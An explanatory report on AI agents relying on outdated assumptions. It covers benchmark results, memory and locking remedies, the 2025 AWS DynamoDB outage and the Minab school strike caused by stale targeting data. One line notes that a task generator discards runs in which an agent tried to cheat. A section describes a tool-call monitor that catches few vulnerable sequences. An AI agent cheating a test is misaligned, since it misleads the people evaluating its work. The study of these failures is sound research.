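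Many of the agent's assumptions aren't in the log. An agent that saves a file in a folder assumes that it has permission, because it usually does. It never writes this assumption down, so a monitor that tests listed preconditions can't check it. If the assumption is false, the agent will find out only if it notices that something has gone wrong.

### Tasks with one broken assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measure how well agents cope with this. Their agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. A program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) takes a task that an agent can already do and makes an altered version in which one assumption is false:

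1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. A language model reads the attempts and lists what they relied on without any guarantee from the instructions, such as where a file is or how a tool behaves.
3. The model proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, then builds the altered environment and writes a solution for it.
4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the new solution works, the original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts.
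5. A model reads the fresh attempts and rejects the task if an agent succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat.

The instructions and the grading stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The final test sets contain 345 pairs of original and altered tasks.

In one task, the agent must restore an updated biography to a website. The altered version of the task enables a version-control feature that reapplies an earlier decision to keep the old biography and reports the conflict as resolved. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised the old text. It retrieved the update in one run, but in the other it accepted the "resolved" status and saved the outdated biography.

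In another task, the agent must count the errors and warnings in some log files. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero for both. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious but repeated the search and reported them anyway. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

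Singh and colleagues define the adaptation gap as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the altered ones. The table shows the results for two of the three test sets, with five attempts at each task.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Altered | Gap | Endless Terminals: original | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
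| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, but scores on the original tasks poorly predicted how much worse. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scored almost 13 points below it on the altered ones. A drop can also look small because the model solved few of the original tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 dropped 14.3 points and Kimi-2.6 dropped 12.4, but those drops were two-thirds of Mistral's original score and only a sixth of Kimi's.

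AGNI selects changes that break a working solution, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. GPT-5.5 may also have an advantage, because it built the tasks and AGNI kept only those that GPT-5.5 could solve. Each change is in place before the run begins, so the test shows what happens when an agent's habits no longer fit its surroundings. This is closer to the problem of old training data than to a bridge closing while the trucks are on the road.

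### Where the failing runs break down

To find out how much of the gap comes from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues gave the agents a version of the instructions that describes it but doesn't explain how to respond. They measured the share of the lost performance that this recovered:

(success when told − success when not told) / adaptation gap

Once told what had changed, the seven models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. At that average, a model whose success rate fell from 90% to 60% would climb back to about 81.5%. A short message from a separate monitor therefore seems to help a great deal, but there is reason not to rely on it alone, since agents that knew exactly what had changed still failed more often than on the original tasks.

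An agent that is told about the change at the start doesn't have to detect it or abandon a strategy halfway through. The researchers therefore had a judge based on GPT-5.5 read the unprompted runs and mark how far each one got.

| Stage reached on altered Endless Terminals tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Identified what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
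| Found a method that got past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem equally often. Once GPT-5.5 had recognised one, it almost always identified the cause and found a way round it, so most of its failures were runs in which it never recognised anything unusual. In about a quarter of its runs, Grok-4.20 recognised a problem but didn't identify the cause, and in others it identified the cause but didn't find a way round it.

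Weaker models were also more likely to repeat an action that had just failed. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5, and 45% of Grok-4.20's retries were immediately followed by another. It completed 64% of tasks when it identified the cause of the obstacle before finding a way past it, but only 20% when it found a way past without identifying the cause.

Part of the difference may come from the reasoning settings, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning off. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also ran without extra reasoning, had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals, and Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

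### Memories that no longer apply

In AGNI's tasks, an outdated assumption usually produces an error or a strange result. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may get no such signal. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first or refer to cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bicycle for this week's commute.

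The benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, which human experts reviewed and edited. In some, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another. The researchers place both conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They then ask three separate questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

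- Does the model detect the outdated belief when asked directly, for example whether the user still cycles to work?
- Does it reject a question that presupposes the old belief, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day?
- Does it act on the new state when the question mentions neither fact, such as a request for a commuting plan?

| Model | Detects the outdated belief | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
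|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33% | 1.5% | 33% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |

The first three columns average results across the two kinds of scenario. Indirect changes were harder to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models tested without added memory software, detected 92% of outdated beliefs when the new message concerned the same fact and 69% when it concerned a different one.

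The low scores in the middle column matter most for planning, because people put their own outdated beliefs into their requests. An officer who asks for the fastest route "over the bridge" implies that the bridge is open. The agent may plan that route even if it would have answered correctly when asked whether the bridge was open.

Some of the scenarios are ambiguous. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the user has moved away, but the user might be on a trip. Similarly, a user with a broken leg might still want a bicycle maintained. This ambiguity probably lowers the scores a little, but it is unlikely to explain why most models accepted nearly every false premise.

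Systems often had the new evidence available when they gave the wrong answer. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory programs they tested. For questions with a false premise, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99% of its answers in those cases were still wrong. The problem began when LightMem stored the new message. Its search found the matching old memory in about 60% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. It kept both versions, as the convoy agent's log did.

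### Changes in the middle of a task

A plan can also fail while an agent is carrying it out. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the simulated world changes partway through. In one example, an agent arranges an insulin delivery to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours. The agent can learn this by looking up the hours again. It then has to cancel the first delivery, find a faster vehicle and plan a direct route.

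The changes fall into nine types. Some depend on time (a booking expires), some on place (a warehouse is locked down), and some on both (an outage spreads from one hub to its regional warehouses). In 30 of the tasks, the change makes success impossible, and the correct response is to recognise this and tell the user.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 35.4%. It completed 42% of the easy tasks, 31% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones, and responded correctly to 52% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored between 32% and 35%, so the ranking of these four models means little. Repeated attempts helped, but the best of the three models tested this way stayed below 50% even when one success in eight attempts counted as a pass.

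The mid-task changes account for only part of the difficulty. Hui and colleagues also ran four models on a version of the tasks without these changes. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably, so static test scores would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a changing environment.

By comparing successful and failed runs, the researchers identified three recurring mistakes:

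- Agents continue to act on the old state. For example, one agent repeatedly tried a route after a blockage had closed it.
- Agents misread the cause. One treated a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tried to fix the wrong problem.
- Agents adapt but don't check the result. One moved resources successfully and stopped, although they didn't cover the demand.

Hui and colleagues call continuing to act on the old state a dominant failure. It resembles the retries in AGNI's failed runs, and it is the mistake a regression check would catch most easily, because "route open" would be on the list of facts the rest of the plan needs.

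Other benchmarks change the environment during a task. According to Hui and colleagues, most of them focus on gradual or predictable changes, such as deadlines. In one of these, Gaia2, information becomes available or obsolete over time.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game. An agent that sees only the area around it must collect three keys and leave through a door. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent's actions can become less reliable. Among five models, the best success rate was 50% on the smallest grid (Gemini 3 Pro), 42% on the middle one (Gemini 3 Flash) and 38% on the largest (Gemini 3 Pro). Noise and hidden rules were active at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of change.

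In the game, the stronger models scanned their surroundings mainly in the first few steps, then almost stopped, although conditions kept changing. Scanning used energy, so doing less of it was partly sensible. But this pattern is the opposite of what agents should do under the rule for rechecking, because the value of another scan grows as the last one gets older.

### Noticing, explaining and changing course

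The three main benchmarks test different situations, so nobody should rank models by comparing scores across them.

| Benchmark | When the world changes | How the agent can find out | Best score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNI | Before the run | A command fails or gives a strange result | 72% to 80%, depending on the test set |
| STALE | Between conversations | A later remark implies it | 55% |
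| STT-Arena | During the task | A tool returns a new result | 35% |

Together, they show that noticing a change, explaining it and changing the plan are separate abilities. Suppose the convoy agent receives a report that the depot's fuel gauge reads zero. It could overlook the report, or read it but blame a broken gauge. It could also conclude that the depot is empty and still send the trucks there, because an officer then asks when they will finish refuelling.

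GPT-5.5's failures on the Endless Terminals tasks were mostly of the first kind, and many of Grok-4.20's were of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the third kind in STALE, where it detected most outdated beliefs when asked about them but rejected few questions based on them. An alert from a monitor would help an agent that overlooks changes much more than one that reads the alert and then accepts the outdated assumption in the officer's question.

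Current models could well do better than these figures suggest, because scores differ widely between older and newer models. In STALE, they range from 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest model in any of these tests is the 31 July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Singh and colleagues used. STALE and STT-Arena appeared in May and tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

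### Keeping a separate record of the current state

One remedy is to check which memories each new message changes when it arrives, instead of relying on the log. Chao and colleagues built a memory program, CUPMEM, that does this. It files memories by subject. When a new conversation comes in, it searches for old memories on the same subject and on others that the news might affect, such as commuting after a change in health. A language model then marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or unresolved. When the user later asks a question, CUPMEM presents only the valid memories as current and blocks questions that assume an outdated one still holds.

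With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's score when it read the full history. Most of the improvement came from detecting outdated beliefs (from 20% to 90%) and rejecting false premises (from 0% to 77%). GPT-4o-mini still scored only 38%, compared with Gemini's 63%, on questions that required the model to recognize without prompting that the new state was relevant and act on it.

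The evidence for CUPMEM comes from a benchmark by the same researchers. The tests used a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might gain less. CUPMEM is still promising for planning, because it withdraws outdated beliefs much as the truth maintenance systems described earlier do.

Chattopadhayay and Halder go further and keep the log away from the model entirely. Their Belief-State Engine calculates a probability for each possible state of the world and shows the model only those probabilities. It updates them in two steps. The first predicts how the world may have changed since the last update:

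predicted(*s′*) = Σₛ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the current probability of state *s*, and T is the chance that the world moves from *s* to *s′* after action *a*. The second step multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of getting the latest observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one.

The prediction step would let such an agent account for the age of its information. If the bridge fails at a rate of 1% a day and nobody reports on it for ten days, the probability that it is open falls from 100% to about 90%. If the previous section's scout, who is right 90% of the time, then reports that the bridge is closed, the probability that it is closed rises to about 49%. A model given only the scout's report may cancel the crossing, but the 49% estimate is a good reason to send a second scout.

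The researchers tested the engine with GPT-4o on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 point but identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the door that seems safe after listening once loses 6.5 points on average. If the first two results agree, that door is safe 97% of the time, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average.

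When the model was given only the latest reading, it opened a door immediately in every game and succeeded in 32 of 40. The results were the same when it had to keep a written description of its beliefs. When it was given the engine's probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 games.

This is weak evidence. In a second batch of games with the same settings, the engine succeeded in only 21 of 25 (84%), barely above the other two versions. On a larger task about attacking a computer network, the differences in score were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither test included a world that changes by itself, so removing the prediction step made little difference. The engine also needs a correct model of how the world changes, which a planner facing an adaptive adversary is unlikely to have. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that the engine's guarantees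 don't hold if that model is wrong.

### Training on changed environments

Developers can also train a model to adapt. Singh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They compared training on 8,000 ordinary tasks with training on 4,000 ordinary tasks plus an altered version of each. All the test tasks were new to the model.

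| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary and altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| Ordinary and altered tasks, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Ordinary training made the model much better at the original tasks but only slightly better at the altered ones, so the gap grew. Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with altered ones raised success on altered tasks from 11.1% to 29.5% without harming performance on the originals. On a harder set of tasks from another source, success after a change rose from 2.7% to 5.0%, a much smaller absolute gain. AGNI generated the altered tasks for both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the kinds of change it makes.

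Hui and colleagues edited 2,212 example runs so that the agent diagnoses a failure before trying again, checks the state after a change and verifies the result at the end. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these runs, then with reinforcement learning, and its score on STT-Arena rose from 10.6% to 27.2%. The model beat several large open models but scored below all five closed models in the comparison, so the abstract's claim that it outperforms frontier models is only partly true. More than two-fifths of the improvement came from the impossible tasks, which make up 13% of the benchmark. The training was therefore particularly good at teaching the model to recognise and report that a task could no longer succeed, which is useful for a planning agent but doesn't produce a new plan.

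In the last row of the table, Qwen3-8B had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues then tried rewarding it for patterns in these labels as well as for success. Two of the three reward schemes raised success on altered tasks by less than one percentage point. The third rewarded new attempts at a fix after the model had labelled an action as diagnosing or revising. After a failure, the model then used one of those two labels within two steps 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed also rose, from 17% to 41%, and its success rate on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

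## What goes wrong when conditions change between the check and the action?

An agent can notice every change that reaches it and still act on an outdated fact, because time always passes between its last check and its action. Suppose the convoy's staff radio the depot at 14:00, the depot confirms that it has fuel, and the trucks arrive at 15:30. At the earlier failure rate of 20% a day, there is a 1.2% chance that the fuel runs out in those 90 minutes, even though the answer was right when the staff got it.

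A program verifies a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old result. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A better check doesn't help, because the change happens after it.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, went down in Northern Virginia because a check had become outdated. Many other services depend on it, and Duolingo and Snapchat were among those with connection problems, according to DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025). CRN's *AWS’ 15-Hour Outage* reports that Amazon said the cause was not a cyberattack.

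Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explained the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The software was conventional automation, not a learned model, but like many AI systems, it had one program making plans and others carrying them out.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can take the request. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently. Each Enactor picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied, and then updates the service's endpoints (the names that programs look up) one at a time. If another Enactor is already updating an endpoint, the Enactor waits and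 tries again.

The table shows what happened at the main endpoint, with invented plan numbers.

| Event | Plan in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then gets held up at other endpoints | 99 |
| The Planner writes many newer plans, and Enactor B applies plan 130 to every endpoint | 130 |
| Enactor B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 130 | 130 |
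| Enactor A finally reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | 100 |
| The clean-up deletes plan 100 | none |

Enactor A's check for newness was correct when it ran. AWS had also made each update a single transaction, so that no endpoint could end up with parts of two plans. But the check happened before the transaction, and nothing repeated it.

A separate weakness in the clean-up led it to delete plan 100 because the plan was old, although the main endpoint had just started using it. The deletion removed every address for the endpoint at once and left the system in an inconsistent state. No Enactor could apply a later plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored all the DNS information by 02:25 Pacific time, just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

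*It wasn't DNS after all* points out that AWS doesn't say why Enactor A was so slow. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a third-party summary of a later talk by an AWS engineer, attributes the old plan to unusual delays in getting a lock. It also describes a race between three Enactors, while AWS's report describes two.

The order of events was unlikely, so ordinary testing would have had difficulty finding the defect. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reconstructs the sequence in TLA+, a formal language that lets software search through possible orders of events. It treats the defect as only the trigger and attributes the size of the outage to deeper weaknesses. The timing supports that view, since some customers reported problems for up to 15 hours, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could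 fix the race.

### Healthy servers with expired leases

One reason for the slow recovery was a rule meant to keep information fresh. AWS rents out virtual computers that run on physical servers, and its management software holds a lease on each server, which is a claim that expires unless renewed. To keep the lease, the software has to complete a check of the server's state every few minutes.

Those checks needed DynamoDB. When the database became unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually ran out. The servers and the virtual computers already running on them stayed healthy. But the software never places a new virtual computer on a server without a lease, so customers who requested new virtual computers got an error about insufficient capacity.

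Enactor A had relied on a check for too long. The lease rule caused the opposite problem, excluding working servers because nobody could confirm that they worked.

Restoring the database did not restore the leases. So many servers needed new ones at once that the attempts timed out before the software could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 04:14 engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the management software, and by 05:28 every server had a lease again. Launches of new virtual machines did not fully recover until 13:50.

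A related fault hit the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. They checked the health of new machines before their network settings had arrived, so machines alternated between failing and passing. The system kept removing healthy capacity until engineers turned off part of the automatic response at 09:36. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

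A convoy planner that deletes expired records could fail in the same way. If a storm cuts the radio link to 20 depots, all 20 fuel counts expire within hours and every convoy stays at base, even if every depot is full. When all 20 depots stop reporting at once, a radio failure is the more likely cause, and the planner should at least report that to the staff.

### Agents that look, think and then act

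A language-model agent has a longer gap between reading a fact and acting on it than most software does, because it has to run the model in between. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark for this fault. They started with 97 office-style tasks, such as managing a calendar or sending a payment, and kept the 66 suitable ones that needed at least two tool calls. They reviewed these by hand and judged 56 to be vulnerable, meaning that a later call relied on something an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime.

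They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- Monitoring the sequence of tool calls and stopping at risky pairs. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Fusing two tools into one, so that the model doesn't run between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

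With all three defenses in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Both figures seem low, given that 55 of the 66 tasks (83%) produced vulnerable plans. The combined test used the automatic monitor to detect vulnerabilities, and a monitor that catches 14% of those 55 plans would find about eight, or 12% of all tasks. If Lilienthal and Hong counted this way, the improvement is about three runs, and most of the vulnerable runs were never counted. The shorter gap between check and action is more convincing, although another user can still change a file in 0.07 seconds.

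*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. Its 14 test cases, five of them on real websites, cover pages that change layout, pages that change a value and steps that expire. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks.

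All ten agents failed every case with a changed value or an expired step. Three handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code. The others click on a position on the screen, where something else may have appeared. Selecting by identity doesn't help with the ticket, because the button is still the right one and only the price has changed.

The researchers' defence records changes to the page while the agent is thinking. Just before the click, it checks that record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. In tests on one of the agents, it prevented the fault in all 14 cases, each run ten times, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Instructing the agent to watch for page updates made no measurable difference, which makes sense because the agent had already looked at the page before the updates happened.

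This defence shortens the gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds but can't remove it, because browsers have no way to freeze a page while an agent acts. The defence also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click with a condition attached and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds.

Agents that control a whole desktop have the same problem. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 over ten tasks (range 3.2 to 13.2). Comparing the screen with the screenshot just before the click is quick, but it misses changes that aren't visible.

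### Checking at the moment of writing

Database designers have long dealt with this fault by moving the check into the action. Suppose the depot keeps a ledger with a version number that rises by one with every change. At 12:00 the convoy's staff read version 17, which shows 5,000 litres unreserved. They then send the request "reserve 3,000 litres if the ledger is still at version 17". If another unit has booked 4,000 litres in the meantime, the ledger will be at version 18 and the request will fail.

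The comparison and the booking have to be one indivisible (atomic) step, so that no other change can come between them. Amazon's fault would not have occurred if each update had been applied only when the endpoint's current plan was older. An endpoint already on plan 130 would then have rejected plan 100. The clean-up needed a similar condition, to delete a plan only if no endpoint was using it.

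A version number also changes when somebody corrects the depot's telephone number, and the ledger would then needlessly reject the convoy's reservation. The ledger can instead check the condition that matters, with an instruction such as "reserve 3,000 litres if at least 3,000 are unreserved".

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting an access right. One experiment used scripted requests and a real database, with each competing change timed to fall between the check and the write.

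| Rule for the write | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked it | Safe completions, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Refuse if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Refuse if the condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

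Checking the data in a separate command before the write gave no protection when the change came right after the check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write, because the gap between the two database commands was so short. Much of the danger for an agent comes from the seconds it spends thinking, and a fresh check after it finishes thinking removes most of that danger.

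The condition rule depends on somebody writing the right condition. When the researchers added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, the rule missed all five. The version rule stopped three but missed the other two because the relevant facts were in different tables, so the record's version never changed. Similarly, the depot's ledger can block a double booking, but it holds no information about the bridge.

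Version numbers also fail if the agent supplies them from memory. In 44% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the competing change happened to bring the record to that number, and the database accepted an unsafe write. Across three small models, this happened in 4.9% of attempts, but it never happened when the surrounding software kept the number instead.

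Agents sometimes retry a refused request. Zheng and colleagues found that agents repeated the unsafe request 48% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed and they received a possibly outdated copy of the record. They repeated it 1.6% of the time when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The depot's ledger should therefore return "only 1,000 litres unreserved" rather than "version conflict".

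In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat a version change only as a reason to recheck a decision. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. If the limit drops to £90, the refund can go ahead. If it drops to £50, or a colleague has already paid, the program blocks the refund. If the product turns out to have had no defect, the agent must plan again. The program gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated just 15 cases, and the developers had written every condition by hand.

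### Locks and leases

A planner can also prevent changes instead of detecting them. A lock keeps everyone else from altering a record until the lock's holder has finished. This is practical for a database command that takes a thousandth of a second, but less so for an agent that thinks for ten seconds while other units wait. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) nevertheless recommends that agents take a lock before they read if a wasted call to the model is a greater loss than the work others can't do while locked out. *REVISE* (2026) relies on detection instead. Agents work from a fixed copy of the data, and the system holds back the effects of their actions until a final check passes. That check uses the same lock as changes to the data, so the data can't change between the check and the release of those effects.

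A lease is a lock with a time limit. The depot could reserve 3,000 litres for the convoy until 16:30, then release the fuel to other units if the trucks haven't arrived. The limit prevents a lost convoy from tying up fuel indefinitely, but a delayed one may arrive at 17:00 believing its reservation is still valid. The depot can guard against this by giving each reservation a number, called a fencing token, and refusing any number that a later one has replaced, but this works only if the person at the pump checks the number.

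### Actions that nobody can make indivisible

All these remedies need a system that holds the fact, carries out the action and can refuse. Few of the convoy's steps have one.

| Step | What could change the fact | Can the check be part of the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel | Bookings by other units | Yes, in the depot's ledger |
| Fill the tanks | Leaks, theft, an attack on the depot | Partly: the pump can refuse an invalid reservation, but a reservation doesn't keep fuel in the tank |
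| Cross the bridge | Floods, damage, an attack | No |
| Drive to the town | Roadblocks, jamming | No |

Guards can act as a kind of lock by keeping other traffic off the bridge, but they can't control the river or the adversary. Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking an irreversible action if the system performing it can't check the facts behind it. That is a sensible default for payments, but applying it to roads and bridges would stop every convoy from leaving base.

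The remaining options are to shorten the gap between the check and the action and to keep a way to stop. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of closing each day. If a scout checks it at 11:55 and the trucks cross at 15:00, there is a 0.13% chance that it closes in between. Checking at 14:55 instead reduces that to about 0.003%. The trucks can also cross one at a time, so that a weakened bridge endangers only one of them.

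Some actions can't be stopped once they've started. An artillery shell can spend a minute in the air, and the crew can't recall it if people walk into the target area while it's in flight. Whoever gives the order has to allow for what could change in that minute, as well as what has changed since somebody last looked at the target, which may have been years ago.

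## How did outdated intelligence lead to the strike on a school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh, a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and had once been part of the base. A wall had separated the two sites for roughly a decade, but a US military database still listed the school's site as an IRGC facility.

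The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about events inside the US military comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The physical evidence is firmer because anyone can examine commercial satellite images of the site, and weapons analysts identified fragments found there as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

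Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Local prosecutors gave the lowest figure, 156 people including 120 children, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Iranian state media reported the highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Aydogan. In November, however, Iran's Press TV gave the total as 168, including 123 children, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Either Iran revised its count or someone mistook the total for the number of children.

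A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll in Minab at more than 150, including about 120 children. It counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two American strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*. That leaves 156 in Minab, which matches the prosecutors' figure, so the two counts may share a source.

### How the site changed

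NPR reviewed historical satellite images and found that the wall between the school and the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's review suggests that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and game markings on the ground. The database entry had therefore been wrong for roughly nine to thirteen years by the day of the strike.

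The rest of the compound was still a naval base. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost of an article from The Independent, describes at least six precise strikes inside the base and a seventh on the school at its north-west corner. The base's continued use may help explain why the error went uncorrected for so long. An analyst who checked only whether the IRGC still used the compound would have correctly concluded that it did, without learning that one corner was now a school.

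The strikes also hit a public health clinic. According to OPB, satellite images show a wall separating it from the base around 2024, and the clinic opened in 2025. An analyst who thoroughly updated the compound's record in 2021 would have found the school but not the clinic, which didn't exist yet, so the record would have been out of date again by the time of the war.

### A note in the wrong system

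The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gathers intelligence on foreign militaries for the Pentagon, maintains the database of potential targets. A "basic encyclopedia" number identifies each site. For decades, the DIA kept these records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which covers foreign military sites, units and equipment. The agency has been building a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to use machine learning to help analysts keep records current.

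Importing an old entry into new software doesn't correct it. A person or program still has to compare the entry with newer evidence. If the import also replaces the date of the last observation with the transfer date, a twelve-year-old entry will look new, as the artillery battery's shell count did earlier.

According to the officials cited by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 but logged remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had picked up changes at the compound, but the finding never reached the main targeting database or decision-makers. Both accounts probably describe the same remarks.

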